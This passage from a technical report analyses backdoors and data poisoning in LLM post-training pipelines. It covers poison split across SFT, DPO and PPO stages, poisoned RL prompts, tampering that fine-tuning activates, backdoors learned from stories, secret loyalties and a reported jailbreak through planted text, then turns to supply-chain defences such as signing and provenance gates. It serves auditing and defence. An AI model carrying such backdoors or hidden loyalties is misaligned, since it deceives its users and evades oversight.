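Other backdoors were much easier to remove. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO deactivated an SFT backdoor that had worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but this result doesn't cover an attacker who also poisons the DPO data.

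### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that later training removes a backdoor if it covers the same behaviour. Clean data contains no examples with the trigger, so any correction has to carry over from prompts without it. Examples of refusing harmful requests seem more likely than examples about cooking to weaken a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

| Study | How the backdoor got in | Clean training afterwards | Success afterwards | Did that training cover the behaviour? |
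|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | poisoned SFT data | at least 100 German questions with English answers | below 30% | yes |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | poisoned data early in SFT | 100,000 harmless examples | near 0% | no |
| Ersoy and colleagues | edited layers | safety training | over 60% | yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | altered base model | SFT and reinforcement learning on coding | 7–20% | partly: the same kind of work |
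| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | poisoned pretraining data | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 1.8% or 50.9% per attempt | partly: ordinary computer commands |

The second and third rows contradict the simple version of this explanation, because they show that coverage is neither necessary for removing a backdoor nor enough to guarantee its removal. Training on harmless examples removed the Llama model's backdoor, which unlocked harmful answers, even though the training data contained no harmful requests. In the decentralised experiment, the backdoor survived safety training that used good answers from the same dataset that had supplied the attacker's bad ones.

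The relevance of the clean data may still affect how much training it takes to remove a backdoor. About a hundred relevant examples greatly weakened one backdoor, while the Llama experiment used 100,000 irrelevant ones to bring another close to zero. This is an inference from two models with different backdoors. A proper test would train the same backdoored model on equal amounts of relevant and irrelevant clean data, and none of these studies does that.

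The best support for the idea comes from an earlier study of poisoned pretraining, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) by Zhang and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, the study's gibberish backdoors survived SFT and DPO, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. This fits the idea, because safety training contains many harmful requests and little that would discourage gibberish. Another possible explanation is that gibberish is easier for a model to learn and retain.

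How the attacker installs a backdoor also matters. When the attacker in the decentralised experiment made the whole change at the start of fine-tuning instead of spreading it out, the same safety training erased it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares poisoned examples written by two different teacher models. Both sets produced a backdoor that worked 100% of the time, but later fine-tuning erased one of the backdoors in four out of five pairings, whereas the other survived with success rates of 54–77%. The paper describes this as a tendency, since it covers only a few models. Hu and colleagues found an even larger difference between two styles of poisoned document at the same poison rate. Documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while sample conversations that demonstrated it gave 3.2%.

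An auditor therefore cannot predict a backdoor's durability from the amount of poison or from how well the backdoor works when new. It is safer to assume that clean post-training may leave a backdoor active. If a developer claims that its safety training would have removed a backdoor, the auditor should ask for a test on that developer's own pipeline with several kinds of planted backdoor.

### The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1

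All of these attacks took place in experiments, but Banerjee and Aarne also cite a case from outside the laboratory. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting text in public code repositories. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post published by the bug-bounty programme 0DIN.

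The post describes a prompt that named Pliny the Liberator and asked R1 to free itself from its restrictions, as Pliny had freed other models. R1 reportedly did so without internet access. Pliny had a public repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, for more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on that repository.

They present no training data, success rate or control test to support this. They could have run an obvious control by repeating the request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The post cites only Figueroa's own message on X as "Confirmation". The prompt openly asked for unrestricted behaviour, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other websites.

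A similar case from about the same time had a different cause. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny claims to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through its search tool, using text planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classified this as indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads the planted text while answering and doesn't need to have been trained on it. That explanation does not apply to R1 if it really had no internet access, but the blog post includes no record of the test that a reader could check.

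DeepSeek may well have collected a public repository along with other code. The evidence that this changed R1's behaviour is weak, so an auditor should not treat the case as a confirmed poisoning. DeepSeek could check whether the repository was in its training data. Showing that the repository caused the behaviour would require comparing R1 with a model trained without it.

### Ranking the example pipeline's suppliers

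The amount of data each supplier provides does little to distinguish the risks posed by the five suppliers in the example pipeline. Even the smallest, vendor D, provides 2,000 items, and 90 poisoned examples would be only 0.45% of vendor A's delivery. The suppliers differ more in how directly they could change the model and how much clean training would follow. The table assumes that only one supplier is compromised.

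| Order | Supplier | What it could change | Clean training that would follow | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base-model developer | all the weights | all post-training | backdoors in supplied weights survived SFT and reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Teacher model B | 5,000 SFT answers and 30,000 preferred answers | only reinforcement learning, after its preferred answers | ordinary text can act as a trigger |
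| 3 | Vendor D | 2,000 environments, including code that runs during training | none | an attacker who edited a quarter of the layers created a strong backdoor |
| 4 | Vendor C | 40,000 preference pairs | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning removed almost none of a surviving backdoor |
| 5 | Vendor A | 20,000 SFT examples | preference training and reinforcement learning | a few dozen examples can be enough, but clean DPO deactivated one SFT backdoor |

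This order matches the ranking by access and vetting, but the experiments support some positions better than others. The base-model developer's rank is the most certain because the developer controls every weight and can test an attack against its own version of a customer's post-training before releasing the model.

Teacher model B comes second because it could poison both SFT and preference training, leaving less clean training to undo the damage. B does not choose the prompts, but the file-path experiment suggests it might not have to, since a trigger can be something people write anyway. None of these studies tested a teacher in exactly this position.

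An outsider who can only post on websites that the base-model developer collects would rank below all five. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. It also estimates that placing 250 poisoned documents would require comments on between 100,000 and 1 million pages, and describes this as feasible with automated posting. At the same 0.13% rate, placing the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would require comments on about 385 million pages.

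Vendor D's rank depends most on the company's own precautions. If D's code can reach the model's weights or other suppliers' files, D could do much of what the base-model developer could, and no later clean training would weaken the result. If the company isolates the environments so that they can only return scores, D should rank below vendor C. D could still reward bad answers, but these experiments give no estimate of how many corrupted environments that would take.

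## Why checking each stage separately misses attacks that span stages

The ranking of the five suppliers assumed that an attacker controls only one of them. An attacker who can tamper with two training stages may achieve far more than testing each stage separately would lead an auditor to expect. Researchers have demonstrated this across real training stages, but the clearest evidence comes from one kind of pipeline and from models with at most 8 billion weights.

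### What separate tests leave out

Suppose an attacker puts an amount a of poison in the SFT data and an amount b in the preference data. Let S(a, b) be the attack success rate in the finished model. An auditor who checks the SFT data and assumes the preference data is clean is estimating S(a, 0). Checking the preference data in the same way estimates S(0, b). Many experiments on whether backdoors survive, such as the one by Hu and colleagues, have the same design.

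The finished model's users face S(a, b). Separate tests predict that rate correctly only if the two effects add up. The gap between the real rate and that prediction is the interaction, I:

I = S(a, b) − S(a, 0) − S(0, b) + S(0, 0)

S(0, 0) is the rate in a model trained without any poison, which is rarely exactly zero. Both separate tests include this rate, so subtracting their results removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once.

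In the example pipeline, a could be poison in vendor A's SFT examples, and b could be poison in vendor C's preference pairs. The rates in this table are invented.

| Poisoned data | Success if the effects add | Success if they are complementary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% |
| vendor A's only | 4% | 4% |
| vendor C's only | 3% | 3% |
| both | 6% | 80% |
| Interaction | 0 points | 74 points |

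A stage-by-stage review produces only the first three rows, which are the same in both columns. If the company accepts anything below 5%, it would approve both vendors in either case. If the effects add, the mistake is small, although several like it could accumulate over a long pipeline. If the effects are complementary, each vendor's poison does almost nothing without the other's, and the company would release a model with a working backdoor.

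The interaction can also be negative when both attacks are dangerous. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time alone and another 70%, their combined success rate, S(a, b), cannot exceed 100%, so the interaction is at most −30 percentage points. An auditor should therefore look at S(a, b) as well as the interaction.

### An experiment with poison at several stages

Sanderson and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea. They trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, for preference training.

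The attacker can replace some examples at a stage but cannot touch the code, the weights or the computers. At the SFT stage, the attacker adds a fixed phrase to some harmful requests and replaces the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, the attacker adds the phrase to some prompts and swaps the labels on the two answers. One attacker normally does both with the same phrase. In a separate test, two attackers who know nothing about each other's data, budgets or aims use different phrases.

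The researchers added the phrase to 250 harmful requests that they had kept out of training and counted how many the finished model complied with. This measure is crude because a reply that only offered to help counted the same as detailed instructions. They therefore also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

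Clean PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor as thoroughly as clean DPO did, leaving its success rate near zero in all four models. Testing each attacker alone in this way gives false reassurance, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion."

An auditor who knew the right phrase would have found the backdoor at once by testing the SFT checkpoint with it. After clean preference training, the backdoor only seemed to disappear from the finished model, but a developer who saw this might reasonably conclude that the problem was gone.

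### Poisoned SFT data followed by DPO

When SFT was followed by clean DPO, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples gave an attack success rate of 0%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. Splitting the 1.5% between the stages, with 0.5% at SFT and 1% at DPO, gave 100%. The researchers conclude that an attacker with a fixed poisoning budget does better by splitting it across stages.

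However, the SFT percentage is a share of the 4,500 refusal examples, while the DPO percentage is a share of the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, so the next table assumes 40,000, the size of vendor C's delivery in the example pipeline.

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Poisoned SFT examples | Poisoned pairs, if there are 40,000 | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
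| 4% | none | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 90 | 200 | 290 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 23 | 400 | about 423 | 100% |
| none | 1.5% | 0 | 600 | 600 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 0 | 800 | 800 | 100% |

Counting poisoned examples rather than percentages strengthens one of Sanderson and colleagues' conclusions and undermines another. The split attack beat the DPO-only attack with about 30% fewer poisoned items, and it would have used fewer with any preference set larger than 4,500 pairs. But they also describe 2% plus 0.5% as a larger budget that did worse than 0.5% plus 1%. With 40,000 pairs it is the smaller budget, 290 items against 423, as it would be with any set of more than 13,500 pairs. Its success rate may have been lower simply because it had half as many poisoned pairs.

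They call the effects at the two stages "additive", meaning that poison at either stage raises the success rate. Their numbers also imply some interaction, with the combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. SFT poison alone contributed nothing, and 1% DPO poison alone presumably did no better than the 92.8% that 1.5% achieved. If so, the interaction added at least 7 points to the split attack's success rate. That is a modest gain, since the difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of the 250 test requests.

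This pipeline is also only weak evidence that stage-by-stage review fails. An auditor who trained a test model with 1.5% of the preference pairs poisoned and everything else clean would have seen the attack succeed 92.8% of the time. Only the test of the SFT data would have given false reassurance.

### Poisoned SFT data followed by PPO

The PPO results support the argument much better. Here the attacker poisons the data that trains the reward model, and the developer uses the same data to run PPO. Poisoning only the SFT data or only 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both, the finished model complied with harmful requests that contained the phrase.

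In Llama-3, the clean reward model's scores clearly differed between prompts with and without the phrase, but only when both stages contained poison. With 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, about 23 poisoned SFT examples were enough to produce a difference. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, resisted the attack even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs.

Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before the attack can work. That is possible, but the evidence is a single resistant model, and their article is inconsistent about it. The text describes the 1.7-billion-weight model as entirely resistant, but the caption of a chart showing a successful combined attack gives that same model. The caption is probably wrong, and the Llama-3 results do not depend on it.

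They offer no theory of why two ineffective attacks should combine, but the ideal solution of the PPO objective suggests one. In that solution, PPO multiplies the odds of a bad answer against a good one by exp((r_bad − r_good) / β), where r is the reward model's score. Sanderson and colleagues set β to 0.3. Suppose a clean reward model scores the good answer 2 points higher, which divides the odds of the bad one by about 786, and a poisoned reward model scores the two answers equally. These scores and the odds before PPO in this table are invented.

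| SFT data | Reward-model data | Odds of a bad answer before PPO | Effect of PPO on the odds | Success after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 to 1,000 | divides by 786 | about 0% |
| poisoned | clean | 10 to 1 | divides by 786 | 1.3% |
| clean | poisoned | 1 to 1,000 | none | 0.1% |
| poisoned | poisoned | 10 to 1 | none | 91% |

The interaction is almost 90 points, even though the two attacks combine in an ordinary way. The SFT poison makes the bad answer likely, and the reward-model poison stops PPO from correcting it. Poisoning only the reward model is not enough, because PPO then starts from a model that hardly ever writes the bad answer. Without SFT poison, the success rate would reach only about 3%, even if the poisoned reward model scored the bad answer one point higher than the good one.

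Real training differs from this calculation, and the two pipelines used different settings. The PPO runs penalized movement away from the reference model three times as heavily as the DPO runs did, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. These differences could explain some of the contrast between the DPO and PPO results.

### A clean stage between two poisoned ones

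Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, but their two-stage experiments can't establish this. In the DPO pipeline, the poisoned pairs can create a backdoor on their own. In the PPO pipeline, the backdoor is still active when PPO begins, so the poisoned reward model may just be failing to remove it, not reactivating it. A proper test would first suppress the backdoor with clean training and then try to bring it back.

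Their three-stage experiment comes close to this. They poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the reward model's training data poisoned. The clean DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not revive it. Results were similar in Llama-3 and Qwen3-8B. This counts against the idea that the backdoor was dormant, at least for this simple attack and this amount of poison.

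When the attacker poisoned both the DPO data and the reward-model data, the backdoor persisted into PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. But the reported results don't include what happened to the DPO backdoor when PPO was clean, so we can't tell whether the reward-model poison was necessary.

A clean stage from a trusted source can therefore break a compound attack, and its position in the pipeline matters. However, backdoors in other experiments survived much more clean training than this.

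### Who would have to be working together

The strongest results come from one attacker who uses the same trigger at both stages. Two independent attackers with different triggers gained little from each other. In a test on Llama-3, the SFT attacker poisoned 1% of the refusal examples and the DPO attacker poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs. The clean reward model gave answers an average score of 1.14 with neither trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Both triggers together scored about the same as the DPO trigger alone.

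In the PPO version, the SFT attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the other attacker's had almost none. The researchers poisoned only 3% of the reward-model data in this test, compared with 5% in the main test, which may partly explain why the triggers were so weak.

An auditor should therefore find out which people, models and software can influence more than one stage. In the example pipeline, teacher model B influences two stages by design, because its answers are used in both SFT and preference training. Vendors A and C have separate contracts, but the same people could still influence data from both if they worked as annotators for both vendors or broke into both through a shared software package.

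Another way to divide an attack is to give each participant only a piece of the trigger. Research on this comes from federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model and keep their own data private. *SoK* (2026) compared image models trained on pieces of a trigger with models trained on the whole trigger. No model needed all the pieces. The best single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, and in 19 of 60 models one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time.

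Splitting the trigger in this way left several partly working backdoors, which may give an auditor more chances to find one. But an auditor who tested only the complete trigger would misjudge what the attackers had planted. Participants in these experiments trained the model together, so the results do not show what would happen if attackers added the pieces in successive stages.

### Reinforcement learning is not exempt

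Sanderson and colleagues left out reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, which they consider resistant because it uses no preference labels. But the prompts often come from outside, and an attacker can use those instead of labels.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (*Backdoors in RLVR*, 2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks. Each poisoned prompt combined a harmful request with a problem whose solution a program could check. The researchers designed the prompts so that a model that refused would usually miss the reward for solving the problem. They did not alter the grader. This table gives the mathematics results.

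| Model | Success after clean reinforcement learning | Success with 200 poisoned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Both columns measure harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. On prompts without it, the clean and poisoned models' safety scores differed by less than one point. Their mathematics scores differed by less than 1.5 points. An auditor who checked every answer key and every line of the grader would have found nothing wrong, because the grader worked as intended.

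The number of poisoned prompts again mattered more than their share, since 200 had much the same effect in training sets of different sizes. The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, succeeding 84.2% of the time after training on mathematics. Longer reasoning did not protect the model, as the attack succeeded 83% of the time with the shortest chains of reasoning and 87% with the longest.

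Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers are long instructions, which makes them easier to search for than the short phrases in other attacks. They tested only backdoors that unlock harmful answers, and they poisoned a single stage, starting from models that other developers had already finished. Their results show that the last stage needs checking, but not whether poisoned prompts would reinforce a backdoor from SFT. When they compared methods, they found, as Sanderson and colleagues did, that attacks through a reward model were the hardest to carry out.

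Graders that are language models give attackers another opening. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such graders, covers poisoned training data and manipulated rubrics, the written instructions for scoring. It warns that a grader's benchmark results do not guarantee its security. In one experiment it describes, an attacker who controlled both the grader and the model being graded could systematically manipulate the results. If the two models came from different suppliers, checking either model alone would cover only part of the attack. The concern applies even to a pipeline that grades mostly by rules, such as Olmo 3's.

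Environments can also contain outside agents. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack on reinforcement learning in general, in which the victim trains alongside another supplier's agent. That agent influences the victim only through permitted interactions. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the attack's success rate peaked above 90%. The result may not carry over to language models, but the agent's position resembles vendor D's in the example pipeline.

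The argument for resistance also assumes a trusted compute provider. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies GRPO, which scores each answer against its group's average, when several parties run the training together. Sanderson and colleagues note that untrusted participants can poison this shared training by supplying bad answers, but leave that case out of their analysis. A developer that pays outside companies to generate answers during reinforcement learning would have to include it.

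### Tampering that appears only after clean training

Another kind of attack needs no poison in the second stage, because clean training activates the harmful behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered open-weight models so that they behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them. The attacker did not need to know which dataset the user would choose.

One of their attacks removed a model's safeguards. The table gives the rates of harmful answers for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The fine-tuning data was an ordinary mathematics dataset.

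| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 24.2% |
| Tampered | 3.1% | 94.7% |

If the second factor is whether the user fine-tunes the model, the interaction formula gives 94.7 − 3.1 − 24.2 + 4.4, or about 72 points. Fine-tuning also weakened the original model's safeguards, so an auditor needs to compare the tampered model with a clean one to see how much the tampering contributed. On three other datasets, the tampered model's rate after fine-tuning was between 55.5% and 92.1%, and the original model's was between 11.0% and 42.7%.

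A second attack made models insert an advertisement into their answers. The tampered version of Microsoft's Phi-2 did so 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 65.3% of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the rate was only 0.6%. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this dataset works directly against the planted behaviour. A third attack, meant to make models refuse ordinary requests, mostly failed, with a highest refusal rate of 25.2%.

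The paper describes the attack as robust to the user's training choices, but its figures are more mixed. With the standard settings, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights inserted the advertisement in 43.6% of its answers after fine-tuning on medical questions. The rate was still 31.1% after five times as many training steps. Doubling the learning rate reduced the share of answers with the advertisement to 0.6%, and a common method that saves computation by training only a few added weights reduced it to 8.8%. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of users may be satisfied if the attack works on some of them, but an auditor of one company needs to know what happens with that company's settings.

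The tampering also lowered the 3-billion-weight model's score on a test of school mathematics from 68.5 to 56.4, and its score on a programming test from 56.7 to 42.7. A customer who could compare the two versions might notice the drop, but the example company has only the version that the base-model developer supplied.

Gloaguen and colleagues did not test models with more than 3 billion weights, because the attack requires much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. *Dormant Backdoor* reports another attack that fine-tuning activates and that requires no knowledge of the later task, so this kind of attack does not depend on one method.

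Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing a model again after fine-tuning it. In their experiments the behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run on the company's own data would often reveal it. They also suggest adding random noise to the weights, or storing them less precisely, to bring the behaviour out with less computation. Each test still has to cover the right behaviour. A company that fine-tuned the tampered Phi-2 for mathematics and tested only its mathematics would probably miss the advertisements.

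### Data that looks harmless

Reviewers can also miss an attack because no single example shows the behaviour the model will learn. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns a general pattern from its training data and applies it in situations the data didn't include.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives an example. The researchers fine-tuned a model on third-person stories about fictional human characters. In 100 of the stories, or 1.7% of the training text, a character responded to bad treatment with sabotage. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice when a user became rude but was otherwise helpful, even though no training example contained an assistant.

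A filter that searches for harmful assistant answers would have found none in this data. A person reading the stories would have seen the sabotage but might have taken it for ordinary fiction. The number of stories is similar to the number of poisoned examples in ordinary backdoor attacks.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports a second case, in which a model with an inductive backdoor gave answers biased towards one country when a question began with a date, even though the question was unrelated to the training task. Several ordinary backdoors shared features inside the model, but the inductive one seemed to belong to a different class. A detector developed on ordinary backdoors may therefore miss inductive ones.

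Sometimes the data contains no visible meaning. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements. They then had it write sequences of numbers and fine-tuned a better-behaved copy on them. Fine-tuning on about 250 sequences raised the rate at which the second copy agreed with false statements by more than 50 percentage points, to about 94%. Numbers from the original GPT-2 served as a control.

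This is weaker evidence than the story experiment. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Vir and Bhatnagar used a program that compares sentence similarity to measure agreement, which is a poor measure of whether a model accepted a false claim. But Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists and a German-speaking model points in the same direction. Auditors therefore cannot determine whether teacher model B was sound by reading its answers, and need to examine the model itself.

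Like the compound attacks, these experiments show that reviewers who check one dataset cannot tell how the model will combine it with everything else it learns. But in each experiment, the researchers put all the relevant data into a single round of fine-tuning, so the results do not show an attack across successive stages.

### Secret loyalties and the untested multi-stage attack

The most ambitious proposals for multi-stage attacks concern secret loyalties, in which a model advances the interests of a particular person, company or government while appearing to work normally. An ordinary backdoor has a fixed trigger and response, whereas a model with a broad secret loyalty would itself determine when to act and what to do.

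*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, includes multi-stage poisoning among the attacks that researchers should test. The rationale is that an attacker could split the necessary data between pretraining and post-training so that each part looked innocuous.

*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines how such an attack might work. An attacker would first use pretraining text, or fine-tuning on invented documents, to teach the model about a fictional character who is secretly loyal to somebody. Later, SFT data would lead the model to adopt that character. The first dataset would look like fiction or background material, and the second would not need to mention the loyalty. In the interaction formula, S(a, 0) and S(0, b) would both be close to zero, because a model trained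 on only the first dataset would know about the character without playing it, and a model trained on only the second would have no such character to play.

Experiments support parts of this. *Story Imprinting* shows that an assistant can take on a trait from fictional characters, and Sanderson and colleagues show that poisoning two stages can succeed when poisoning either one alone fails. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first models deliberately built with narrow secret loyalties, meaning that they favour a particular party under limited conditions. The models were made by fine-tuning, and the tests included versions in which poison made up as little as 3.125% of the training data.

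These results fall well short of a broad loyalty. As the LessWrong post itself notes, subtly favouring someone or imitating a known character is very different from planning strategically on somebody's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne consider models that scheme for an attacker the most severe long-term threat, but think current models lack the awareness and ability to do it. They also doubt whether poisoned pretraining data could instil such a loyalty, because the attacker might need more precise control over the model's behaviour than planted text allows.

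Their doubt applies less to an attack that continues into post-training, where a supplier can shape answers directly. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data, which would make the second half of a split attack easier to deliver. A convincing demonstration would need four models: one with only the character, one with only the later SFT data, one with both and one with neither. Forethought's agenda still lists split attacks of this kind as something to test.

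## Applying software supply-chain controls to post-training

An auditor who wants to consider several suppliers together needs reliable records of what each one contributed. Software developers have built tools for keeping such records about code, and the tools work on any file, including a dataset or a set of weights. They can show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the original file was harmless.

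### Hashes and signatures

A hash reveals a change only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the original hash. An attacker who can replace vendor C's file in the example pipeline can often replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature removes this weakness. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker without the private key can't make a valid signature for an altered file.

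Most models consist of several files. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a format for signing these files together, which they developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list, so nobody can swap a file without invalidating the signature. The list can include datasets, but fields for training-data sources were still only planned when the format came out in June 2025.

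The company in the example could also hash each of vendor C's 40,000 preference pairs separately. Comparing these hashes between two deliveries would show which pairs changed, whereas a hash of the whole file shows only that something changed. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up 1.28 megabytes.

Private keys can leak, so Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived ones. The signer logs in through an identity provider and signs with a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. To verify a model, the user must specify the signer they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. A valid signature from an unknown account shows only that someone with access to that account signed the file.

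The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, says that a signature guarantees only that a model has not changed between signing and checking. It therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking it again just before loading it. If the developer signs only at publication, an insider can alter the model beforehand, and the altered version will carry a valid signature.

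### Signed records of how a file was made

An attestation adds information about the file's history. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a supplier can sign:

- integrity claims, that a file has a certain hash;
- provenance claims, that a certain process made it from certain inputs;
- property claims, for example that a model reached a certain score on a benchmark.

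The recipient decides whose claims to accept and can stop trusting a supplier whose claim turns out to be false. This gives an honest business a reason to be careful, but it does less to deter an intruder, who may need to succeed only once.

The open framework in-toto uses signatures to document a sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that names the steps and the people or machines allowed to carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. In-toto's *Specifications* lists version 1.0 as the stable release of both the main specification and a separately developed attestation format.

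Suppose the company's filter removes 1,500 of vendor C's pairs. The record of the filtering step contains one hash for the 40,000 pairs that went in and another for the 38,500 that came out. If the input hash in the training record doesn't match the filter's output hash, somebody changed the file between filtering and training.

If an attacker altered the filtering program, all the hashes would still match. The company could catch this by running an approved copy of the filter on the original file and comparing the outputs, because an ordinary filter always gives the same output for the same input.

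### How hard the record is to forge

A signed record is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), currently at version 1.2, is a specification that grades this reliability. Its *Build* track has three levels above zero. The table applies them to the program that assembles vendor C's dataset.

| Level | Requirement | Protection for vendor C's dataset |
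|---|---|---|
| 1 | a record of how the file was made | helps to catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | a hosted platform generates and signs the record | a file altered afterwards no longer matches its record |
| 3 | the platform also isolates runs and keeps its signing keys away from the user's own program | even the assembly program cannot forge the record without exploiting a serious flaw in the platform |

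SLSA's concept of "source" fits AI data poorly. SLSA traces a file back to material that people directly wrote or reviewed, and goes no further. Teacher model B wrote 30,000 of the better answers in vendor C's pairs. Unless people reviewed those answers, they are the output of an earlier process, and tracing them means finding out how B's developer trained B.

An SLSA level also covers only one file, not the inputs used to make it. Vendor C could assemble its dataset at level 3 from answers for which B's provider keeps no records. SLSA's designers chose this so that companies could start with their riskiest components instead of waiting for every supplier further up the chain. An auditor therefore has to ask for the level of each input separately.

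SLSA also does not cover malicious producers, and it has no solution for them when their source code is closed. This gap matters in the example pipeline because the two suppliers that could do the most harm, the base-model developer and B's provider, both keep their training data private.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a product. SLSA's documentation compares this list to a food label, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

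The two dominant bill-of-materials formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) covers version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which can describe machine learning models as well as software. Version 2.0 is in preparation, according to CycloneDX. SPDX became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, in 2021, and its later version 3.0 can describe AI models and datasets.

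Either format could hold much of the inventory for the example pipeline, but a bill of materials contains only what the supplier declared. If vendor C left teacher model B off its list, the list would still be correctly formatted, and C could still sign it.

### Logs and separation of duties

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. One way to build one is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new entry. Altering an old entry then changes every later hash, so an auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. This check can't detect omissions, such as data that an engineer added to a training run without logging it.

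Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, regular rehashing to confirm that nothing has changed, and separation of duties so that nobody can alter a dataset or deploy a new model alone. SLSA's documentation describes a software case in which a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected money to himself. A required second reviewer could have caught the change.

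A second approval helps only if it is independent of the first. An attacker who has stolen two engineers' credentials can give both. Approval is also a weaker check on data than on code. A reviewer can read a ten-line code change, but a reviewer who approves 40,000 new preference pairs is mostly confirming that the delivery was expected.

### A gate for datasets and models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining these tools in a gate that every dataset, model and package would have to pass before a developer used it for training or released it. The four-page position paper describes a design and a plan for testing it but reports no measured results.

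Each item arrives with two sets of claims. Training claims cover how somebody made the item, and suppliers provide them as in-toto attestations signed through Sigstore. Release claims cover what the item is and how to use it safely. They come in a CycloneDX bill of materials, together with evidence such as scan reports. The gate then does the following:

- checks that the claims are complete and the file format is safe to load;
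- verifies any signatures and provenance records;
- scans packages and files for malicious code;
- optionally takes in results from tools that run the item and watch its behaviour.

The developer's policy determines whether the gate allows, quarantines or blocks an item. The gate quarantines items with missing evidence rather than blocking them, because many legitimate suppliers do not sign anything. It records the reason for each decision.

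Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public website, in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists fixes, such as converting it to a safe format. If the team opens the model in an isolated environment and it tries to make unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

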